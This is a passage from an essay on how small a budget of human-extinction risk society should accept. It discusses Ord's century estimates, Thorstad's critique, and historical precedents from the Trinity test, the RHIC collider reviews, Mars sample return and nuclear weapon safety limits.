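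Some people would want a far smaller budget. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives acceptable risks from three duties to future people, which he calls fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All of these risks are at or below 10⁻²⁰. If we read that as a yearly limit, the total risk over a billion years would be at most 1 in 100 billion, which is one ten-billionth of a 10 percent budget. The F-N line with a slope of −2 gave almost the same yearly figure by an unrelated method.

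### A mean lifespan or a date?

A planner could also start from a mean lifespan. A mean of a million years corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million each year. At that risk, the chance of lasting a million years is only 37 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance of ending within about 105,000 years. A 90 percent chance of lasting a million years requires a mean of about 9.5 million years.

Choosing a date forces the planner to decide how much risk of falling short is acceptable. But nothing after the date counts, so a million-year plan would permit a machine that was certain to destroy everyone in year 1,000,001. Planners could fix this by moving the date forward every year, so that humanity always has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next million years. However, a constant yearly risk of 1 in 9.5 million still makes eventual extinction certain. Ord wants a budget for the whole future,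 which works only if the risk keeps falling.

### Dividing the budget

The formula spreads the risk evenly over time, but the budget can also be divided unevenly. An even spread over a million years gives each century a risk of about 1 in 95,000. If people alive now used half of the budget over the next hundred years, they could run a total risk of 5.1 percent, nearly 5,000 times the even share, and everyone after them would have half the yearly allowance. That may be reasonable if today's dangers are hard to reduce quickly, but only one century could do it, because a second century that used the same amount would exhaust the budget.

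Giving each dangerous technology an equal share of the risk budget is simple. British officials took the same approach with Concorde, dividing their total equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions. Here too, each share depends on the number assumed, so if there turn out to be 1,000 dangerous technologies rather than 100, each share is a tenth as large. A developer could also double its allowance by persuading the regulator to count one technology as two.

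Dividing the risk budget according to the cost of reducing risk is cheaper overall than dividing it equally. Suppose two technologies may together add 2 in a billion a year, and each halving of risk costs $1 billion for the first and $4 billion for the second. The total cost is lowest when a further small cut in risk would cost the same for either technology, which happens when the first gets a fifth of the allowance and the second gets four fifths. Compared with equal shares, society spends $1.3 billion more on the first and $2.7 billion less on the second. HSE follows similar reasoning when it sets a stricter limit for new houses near a chemical plant than for old ones. However, this method gives the largest share to the technology that is hardest to make safe, whether or not anyone needs that technology.

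*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also takes benefits into account, treating an AI developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities. A developer that wants its models to write better code might allot more of the budget to cyberattack risk, with experts advising on benefits and priorities. In the paper's invented example, the developer must keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in cyber damage below 1 percent. Society can recover from damage like that, so the developer can have a new budget every year.

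Some of an extinction-risk budget should also go to dangers nobody has thought of. *Extinction of the human species* warns that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible and may bring risks of accidental disaster. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 over the next century, which is about a sixth of all the risk he estimates. If that proportion is roughly right, a regulator should hold back at least a sixth of the budget. The regulator would be under constant pressure to release this reserve, because only known technologies have companies and customers to argue for them.

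A regulator has to enter one-off risks in the budget differently from recurring ones. Over a million years, a single test with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction uses about as much of the budget as a machine that adds a 1 in 100 million chance every year. Applying a yearly limit to the year of the test would be far too strict. But the regulator also has to check that a risk really is one-off. A company that releases a new and more dangerous system every year is creating a recurring risk, even if it describes each release as a single step.

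A regulator also miscounts if it simply subtracts each risk's probability from the budget. A critic makes this point in the discussion of *Risk Contracts*, an online essay that proposes a market in permits to endanger the world. Adding the probabilities for seven rounds of Russian roulette gives a seven-sixths chance of death, but the actual chance is 72 percent. Subtracting −ln(1 − p) for each risk p fixes this, because these amounts add up exactly for independent risks. A 10 percent budget is 0.105 in these units, and a 1 percent risk uses up 0.01005. The correction makes no practical difference for very small risks, as the essay's author replies.

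### Credits, and developers who share a budget

Some technologies would lower other risks. Suppose that existing dangers add up to 1 in a million a year, and a new technology would halve them while adding 0.2 in a million of its own. The total would fall to 0.7 in a million. If the regulator counted only the added risk, it would have to ban the technology, because 0.2 in a million is nearly twice the whole million-year allowance. If it counted the net effect, it would instead credit the technology with a reduction of 0.3 in a million.

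Safety engineers already have a version of this rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if other risks have been reduced by at least as much. For extinction risk, regulators need to check carefully how much credit a technology gets for such reductions. If two technologies each halve the existing risk, together they remove three quarters of it, so a regulator that gave both full credit would count a quarter of the risk twice. A developer should also get no credit for a reduction that would have happened without its product. Timing matters too, because a technology may add risk from the first day, while the reduction depends on people using it well for centuries.

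Developers can together exceed an extinction-risk budget even if each is careful by its own standard. Suppose ten companies each accept a one-off extinction risk of 1 percent. Each uses about a tenth of a 10 percent budget for the next million years. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 9.6 percent, which leaves almost nothing for natural hazards or anyone else. The total would be lower if the products would all fail for the same reason, but no company can know that by looking at its own product.

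*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing AI companies. At full speed, they run a combined 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. In another scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the total to 40 percent. The paper presents these figures as scenario inputs, not estimates. If the three companies contributed equally and independently, a total of 40 percent would mean about 16 percent each, so a cap based on only one company's risk would miss most of the danger. Competition makes things worse, and removing it in the model closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating.

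Even a single AI developer may not know the total risk it creates. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers mostly judge the acceptability of each risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often don't explain how to add the risks up.

### How much of the budget is this century using?

Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. That alone exceeds a 10 percent budget for all time. Even if every later century were safe, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be 83 percent. A 20 percent budget would cover this century but leave only 4 percent for all later centuries.

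| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Share of a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 | 100% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 32% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 32% |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 | 19% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
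| All risks | 1 in 6 | 173% |

(The rows add up to more than the total because Ord rounds his figures.)

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would last six centuries on average and would have a 16 percent chance of lasting ten. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period can therefore last only a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

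His estimate for AI multiplies two guesses. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they lose control of their future if they do. A regulator deciding whether to allow such a system would have to use the 20 percent figure, because the 50 percent only accounts for the chance that nobody builds one. A 20 percent risk is more than twice the budget.

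All these numbers are very uncertain. Ord says they should be the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times higher or lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online review, finds even that surprisingly precise and suggests that some might be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. Other people have given similar totals; attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, for example, gave a median of 19 percent. But people who study this subject read one another's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

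The estimates also cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He knows of no scientific account of how a war with today's nuclear arsenals would kill everyone. A budget for extinction alone should therefore be compared with a figure below one in six, though how far below is hard to say.

If the true risk were a third of Ord's figure, this century would still use more than half of a 10 percent budget. If it were a fiftieth of his figure, or 1 in 300, this century would use about 3 percent of the budget. A single century at that risk would fit within the budget, but the risk would still be more than 300 times an even share over a million years.

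In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers, saying that his earlier estimates had not changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen because the worst emissions scenarios had become implausible and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Vaccine development had become much faster, but scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the largest technology companies had started racing one another.

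### Is the budget achievable?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that stating existential risk as a total over a very long period makes enormous reductions in risk look tiny. He begins with Bostrom's claim that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

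That reduction is an increase of 1 in 100 million in the chance of surviving the whole billion years, so the chance has to be at least that high afterwards. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant r,

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸,

which gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives the slightly higher figure.) Many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so they would have to reduce it about 100,000 times to get even this very poor chance of survival.

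A 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of about 1 in 95 million per century. This is 175 times lower than the risk that gives Thorstad's 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Measured in factors of ten, most of the reduction in risk is therefore needed to reach even Thorstad's chance.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online essay, objects that the risk may not stay constant, because very advanced AI might reduce it almost to zero for billions of years. The essay supposes a 10 percent chance that such a safe state is possible, and a 10 percent chance that nothing destroys humanity before it reaches that state. Humanity would then have about a 1 percent chance of surviving the billion years, a million times Thorstad's figure. Nobody has measured either probability, but it would take strong reasons to put either one near zero.

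This is a good reply to Thorstad's doubts about the value of reducing risk, because that value depends on the mean lifespan. It helps much less with setting a risk budget, because a planner who wants a 90 percent chance of survival can't accept a 1 percent chance, however long the mean lifespan is.

Thorstad also points out that people today have little control over the risk a thousand centuries from now, and he thinks they should focus on the risk in their own century and the ones near it. A yearly allowance is compatible with that advice because it sets a limit that each generation can try to meet, even though none of them controls the total risk.

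### Does the risk we have survived count as spent?

The critic in the discussion of *Risk Contracts* would say that if humanity survives a one-in-six risk this century, it has its full risk budget again afterwards. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying on the road, but if they get home safely, they have as much life left to risk on Saturday as if they had stayed in.

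The critic is right about the probabilities, since a risk that has passed can no longer hurt anyone. But if people treat survival as permission to begin every century with a new budget of 10 percent, and use all of it each time, humanity will last ten centuries on average, even though each generation stays within its budget.

Counting past risk against the budget permanently creates a different problem. A century at a one-in-six risk would use up a 10 percent budget, and every later generation would have to keep its risk at zero. In a similar example from Thorstad, the target is a risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, so 100,000 later generations would have to reduce their risk to zero to compensate. They couldn't do this, and it would be strange to expect them to try because their ancestors were reckless.

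The best rule is probably to keep the same yearly limit regardless of how much risk earlier generations took. If we exceed the limit, people in the year 3000 can't restore our 90 percent chance of surviving a million years, but humanity would still have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next million years if it kept the risk to 1 in 9.5 million a year from then on. The weakness of this rule is that a generation that exceeds the limit never has to make up for it by taking less risk later.

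### Who could enforce it?

Regulators set limits for aviation, but no organisation has that authority over the world's extinction risk. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that if one country holds back from a dangerous technology, others may go ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. He puts his hopes in institutions that help countries act together, and doesn't recommend campaigning against technological progress.

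*Risk Contracts* suggests a market instead. Everyone would start with a tiny allowance of extinction risk, and anyone planning a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough from other people, much as companies buy permits to emit carbon dioxide. In the essay's example, each person's allowance is 5 in a trillion, which adds up to 4 percent across 8 billion people. Sellers would also have to use some of their own allowance to cover the chance that the buyer breaks the rules.

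The main objection is that nobody can measure a risk of 5 in a trillion the way regulators can measure carbon dioxide. The author replies that an upper bound would be enough, and that rocket engineers already calculate such bounds for their components. Critics point to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed after its managers had calculated that their risk was low. They add that people who trust a model often take more of the risks it leaves out. A price on risk could make this worse, because a company could save money by taking risks that the official method doesn't count.

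Enforcement between generations is even harder. Thorstad notes that each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm of extinction, that people tend to be impatient and only moderately altruistic, and that nobody can monitor or punish those who live after them. Each generation therefore has a reason to take more than its share of the risk and to expect later ones to do the same. The permanent AI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe might be able to hold every generation to the same limit, but it would have to overrule people who had no say in setting it. Thorstad asks whether there are ethical limits on binding later generations this way, but does not answer the question.

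## How small a risk of destroying the world have people accepted in practice?

No government has set a limit on extinction risk. But scientists and officials have several times gone ahead with something that might conceivably have destroyed the world, and a few of them said how much risk they would accept. They based their numbers on very different things, and no one gave a number for the largest of the four dangers described here.

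### The first atomic test

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made some nuclei fuse, and the energy they released made others fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, say Teller spread this fear among his colleagues at the meeting.

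Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, checked it and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Bethe recalled this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2015) reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is transparent. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition easier. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched.

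Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, fusion at 11 billion degrees would have supplied only a thousandth of the energy lost, and a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees. The margin shrank at higher temperatures, to a factor of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely using up about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

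The surviving report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere dates from 1946, a year after Trinity, and stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test, but the report ends less firmly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommend further work because their argument is complex and lacks good experimental support. They don't give a probability of ignition.

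The number came later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. In her version, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. It would also have used up about 28 years of the last section's risk budget for a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years.

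Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains nothing from which to derive it. Bethe gave two explanations. In the 1970s, after a radiation physicist repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

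Compton may never have set a limit if Buck misunderstood him, but if Compton invented the number, he may still have meant it as a limit. Kent thinks it more likely that Compton invented it, because he never corrected the article and would surely have wanted to deny gambling with humanity's future. But silence is weak evidence, and Compton died in 1962, three years after the article appeared. The figure has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's figure.

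The physicists who did the calculations therefore went ahead because they believed the risk was zero, but Compton, an administrator, may have believed it was just under three in a million. If so, he alone chose that limit for everyone alive, in secret and during a war.

The test was close to a one-off risk, even though several countries later exploded about 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Whether air can burn depends on the laws of physics, which were the same for every test, so the first explosion removed most of the doubt. Later tests could add to the danger only if they were much bigger or took place somewhere new, such as under water.

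### The collider and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In a letter published in *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a different disaster, involving "strangelets", was more worth discussing but not plausible. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, his reply prompted a surge of press questions.

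Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would collect electrons and behave like an ordinary atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, growing each time. If nothing stopped it, it could eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

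Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), dismisses black holes because gravity at RHIC would be far too weak to form one. For strangelets to cause a disaster, it lists four conditions that would all have to hold: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it survive long enough, a collision can produce one, and the stable form has a negative charge. Busza and colleagues considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster.

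The panel also wanted evidence that depended less on theory, so it considered the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about 5 billion years. Some are iron nuclei, and some of those hit iron in the rock. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, while the Moon has had about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, nearly all at far lower energies. The panel thought that lower energies were, if anything, more likely to produce strangelets. So if RHIC could easily make a dangerous strangelet, the collisions on the Moon should have made one that destroyed the Moon long ago.

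However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would fly onwards and probably break up. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Busza and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only one strangelet in 10 million would survive on the Moon. They then calculated how many survivors there should have been if dangerous strangelets were common enough for RHIC to make one. They got 5 billion if slower iron collisions are a fair substitute for RHIC's, 50,000 if only nuclei as heavy as gold count, and 10,000 if only collisions at RHIC's energy count. With both restrictions, the number fell to 0.1, so the Moon's survival did not show that RHIC was safe.

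The report said that the cases with 50,000 and 10,000 surviving strangelets left "a comfortable margin of error". The margin would be comfortable if the only worry were a machine almost certain to destroy the Earth. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number of surviving strangelets on the Moon in the second case would fall from 10,000 to one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of lasting until now. The Moon's survival is therefore quite compatible with a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth, or 600,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion.

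After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the phrase. In its revised report, it improved the bounds tenfold and declined to say how high a risk would be acceptable. The revision came too late to affect the US government's decision to approve the experiments, which Kent understood was based partly on the original version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the original.

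### Safe for 500 million years

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that were more like RHIC's. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and such a collision could leave a strangelet nearly at rest. The strangelet would drift into gas that forms a new star, and later destroy the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets could not have raised this rate by more than half without anyone noticing.

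From this they calculated that each collision at RHIC has at most a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is at most

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year,

or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the ten years that RHIC was due to run. They concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years.

Dar and colleagues mistook the mean lifespan for a safe period. Over 500 million years, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to one expected disaster, and a 63 percent chance of at least one. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, RHIC could run for only 5 million years before the total risk reached 1 percent, and for only 500 years before it reached one in a million. They made the same mistake when they said that running RHIC for 5 million years would still be safe from a slower kind of disaster, for which their bound was a hundred times weaker.

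Busza and colleagues made a related error in their first version. They described the bound from supernovae as 100 million times lower than safety required, but at the level they took as the requirement, RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years.

None of these errors shows that RHIC was dangerous. The figures are upper bounds, so the true risk may be zero, and Kent says that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments convincing. But the bounds also depend on assumptions, and in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he found several ways they could fail. The Earth's survival since RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 does not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived that too.

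### Kent's limits

Kent's test for a bound is to ask whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was exactly that high. To answer it, he multiplies the risk by the number of people it would kill. For the main bound from supernovae,

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

| Bound on the risk from RHIC | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, slower iron collisions (revised) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
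| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, nuclei as heavy as gold (revised) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, iron at RHIC's energy (revised) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

In daily life, few people would call a risk of 2 in 100 million large, since it is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. For RHIC, though, a risk of that size of killing everybody meant 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people through some ordinary radiation hazard, and he guesses that most people would draw the line somewhere below ten deaths. If a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as causing the expected number of deaths for certain, the bound from supernovae isn't good enough by itself.

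Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind that bound, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". Anyone who agrees needs a reason to give deaths less weight when they all happen at once. Most people who don't weight all deaths equally give more weight to those in large disasters, as in the steeper F-N lines.

Next, Kent asks what limit would be consistent with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the designers of sites for solid nuclear waste to keep the yearly risk of serious harm below 10⁻⁵, and to go on reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, so he takes five as a representative number. The world's population in 2003 was 1.2 billion times larger, and

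10⁻⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

He says an acceptable risk should be well below this figure. A civilisation whose yearly risk equalled the figure would last a quadrillion years on average, about 70,000 times the present age of the universe.

This is the same kind of scaling as an F-N line with a slope of −1, which gave about 10⁻¹² a year when it started from HSE's limit for industrial accidents. Kent's result is about a thousand times stricter because he starts from the rule for nuclear waste, which, as he reads it, allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year, while HSE's limit allows 0.01. The risk limit that is consistent with existing policy therefore depends on which policy is chosen.

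His use of the waste rule is also open to question. The board limited the risk to each of the people most exposed, and he converts this into a limit on an accident that kills five of them. If we apply the rule to individuals instead, RHIC passes easily, because the bound from supernovae puts each person's risk at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year at most, which is 1/500 of the board's stricter figure. But like HSE's limits for individuals, the rule would then not account for how many people die together.

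Both calculations count only people who are alive now. Kent thinks future lives matter equally, partly because much of the value of our own lives comes from belonging to a continuing history. The board's guidelines also say that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people today. He supposes that about 10¹⁰ people will be alive at any time, that each will live for 100 years, and that humanity could last as long as the Earth stays habitable, about a billion years. The number of lives at stake is then

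10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁷,

which is 10 million times the present population. Dividing the earlier limit by 10 million gives 10⁻²² a year.

He calls this calculation crude, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that humanity can expect another billion years. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, the number of future lives would be about 100 times the present population, and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁷.

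To the objection that such limits are Utopian and would stop science, Kent replies that regulators already use limits of one in a million, and that nobody has shown that much lower limits are unachievable for particular dangers. He argues that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk at RHIC a great deal. He accepts that stricter limits would delay some experiments and prevent others. His calculations leave out the benefits of an experiment, an objection discussed in the next section.

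He also wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in it. At RHIC, the laboratory's director chose the panel, which concluded that there was no reason for delay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's rival laboratory in Europe. Outsiders might therefore want someone else to decide how much risk was acceptable, even if the panel's physics was right.

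### The asteroid test

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the collider's risk with the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well kill everyone. Since some people might survive, the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids is about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. A more cautious version requires it to be far below that.

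RHIC's result depends on which bound we use, and on which version of that bound. The bound from supernovae, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is within the natural range but twice the usual limit. The bounds from the Moon run from 1,000 times above the limit to 500 times below it, and the strongest of them assumes that slower iron collisions are a fair substitute.

The test is attractive because people can apply it without putting a value on future generations or choosing a slope for an F-N line. If humanity has always lived with a certain risk, adding a much smaller one hardly changes its prospects. Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this argument persuasive and many others find it entirely irrational. He agrees with the second group, though he doesn't dismiss the test outright.

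His main objection is that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would add very little to that total, but nobody would accept this as a defence. His other objection is that people can reduce the risk from asteroids. This objection has become stronger since he wrote, because in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. If better defences cut the natural risk a hundredfold, a collider that had barely passed the test would fail it without having become any more dangerous.

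The test also doesn't limit how many technologies can pass. A hundred of them, each with a risk of 10⁻⁹ a year, would together create a risk of 10⁻⁷ a year, at least ten times the risk from asteroids. The American safety goal for people living near reactors also compares new risks with existing ones, but it allows a new risk of only 0.1 percent of the existing risk. If the asteroid risk is 10⁻⁹ a year, the same proportion gives a limit of 10⁻¹² a year, which is coincidentally close to the figure from HSE's industrial limit. Many technologies could meet this stricter limit before their combined risk matched the risk from asteroids.

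### Samples from Mars

Space agencies had a numerical limit on the risk of contaminating Earth with Martian life well before they had a mission to apply it to. If rocks brought back from Mars contained living organisms, some might escape and harm life on Earth. Under the limit, each mission must have less than about a one in a million chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle into the Earth's environment.

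Mission planners were already using this figure in the early 2000s for particles at least 0.2 micrometres across, about the size of the smallest known free-living microbes. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel reviewed the rule for the European Space Agency. It kept the one-in-a-million figure but reduced the particle size to 0.01 micrometres, because biologists had learned more about viruses and other tiny particles that carry genes between organisms. The panel allowed some flexibility for particles up to 0.05 micrometres if engineers could not meet the stricter size.

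The Mars rule applies a limit of one in a million to an event that could, in the worst case, affect the whole planet. Many regulators treat a risk to an individual as too small to worry about at that same level, as HSE does at its lower line. The Mars limit wasn't based on an estimate of harm, which nobody could make.

However, a released particle is very unlikely to cause a disaster. It would have to contain something alive, which would have to survive on Earth, spread, and do serious harm. The limit applies only to the chance of release, the one factor that engineers can calculate, and not to these four steps. If each step had a 1 in 100 chance, given the ones before it, a mission exactly at the limit would have a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of causing a disaster. If all four were certain, the chance would be one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths if the disaster killed everyone.

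Pieces of Mars already fall to Earth regularly as meteorites, and the insides of some never became hot enough to kill microbes. As with the Moon and RHIC, the natural case isn't quite the same. Most of these rocks spent hundreds of thousands of years or more exposed to radiation in space, while a spacecraft would bring its samples back in months and protect them on the way.

No mission has yet had to meet the limit. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples on Mars since 2021, but the estimated cost of fetching them reached $11 billion, with a return in 2040. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Congress withdrew support from the existing programme and left $110 million for related technology and other future Mars work. In November, Smith's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026) reported that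 the agency was starting again. Its new study team is due to begin work in January 2027 and deliver a final report in the winter of 2027–2028, according to *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home* (2026).

China may be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. It plans two launches in 2028 for its Tianwen-3 mission, which should return at least 500 grams in about 2031, according to David in *Winning the Red Planet race*. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but it gives no probability. The limit of one in a million is a planning rule, so a country that used a looser one would not breach any numerical limit in the treaty.

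### Nuclear weapons

The United States has precise limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon explodes by accident. Carl Walske, chair of the committee that linked the armed forces with the weapons laboratories, set them out in 1968, and engineers now call them the Walske criteria.

| Situation | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion from a faulty component, in normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
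| Nuclear explosion in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or plane crash | 1 in a million per accident |
| Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million per event |

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each had exactly met the first limit, the chance that any of them would explode during normal storage and handling over their lifetimes would have been about 3 in 100,000. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each accident had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, the total risk would have been similar, but most of the weapons involved were older than the criteria. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had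 prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding.

A 1955 US Army study proposed a much looser limit, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). The study looked at how often earthquakes, floods and tornadoes had devastated parts of the United States, and suggested allowing accidental nuclear explosions at the same rate as natural disasters that did similar damage. That rate was 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 a year for a smaller atomic bomb. Physicists made the same kind of comparison decades later, using asteroids.

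All these limits concern a weapon that explodes when nobody has ordered it to. They don't cover one that a leader decides to use, even if that decision is a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had believed the warning and his superiors had launched, every warhead used could still have met the Walske criteria.

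No nuclear-armed country has published a limit on the probability that deterrence will fail. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, tried in 2008 to estimate that probability in the way engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, he broke one path to nuclear war into steps and multiplied their probabilities. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, or 6 percent a year. He thought that about a third of such events would lead to a crisis, that 10 to 50 percent of crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 percent of those uses would lead to full-scale war. The low estimate is

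0.06 × ⅓ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year,

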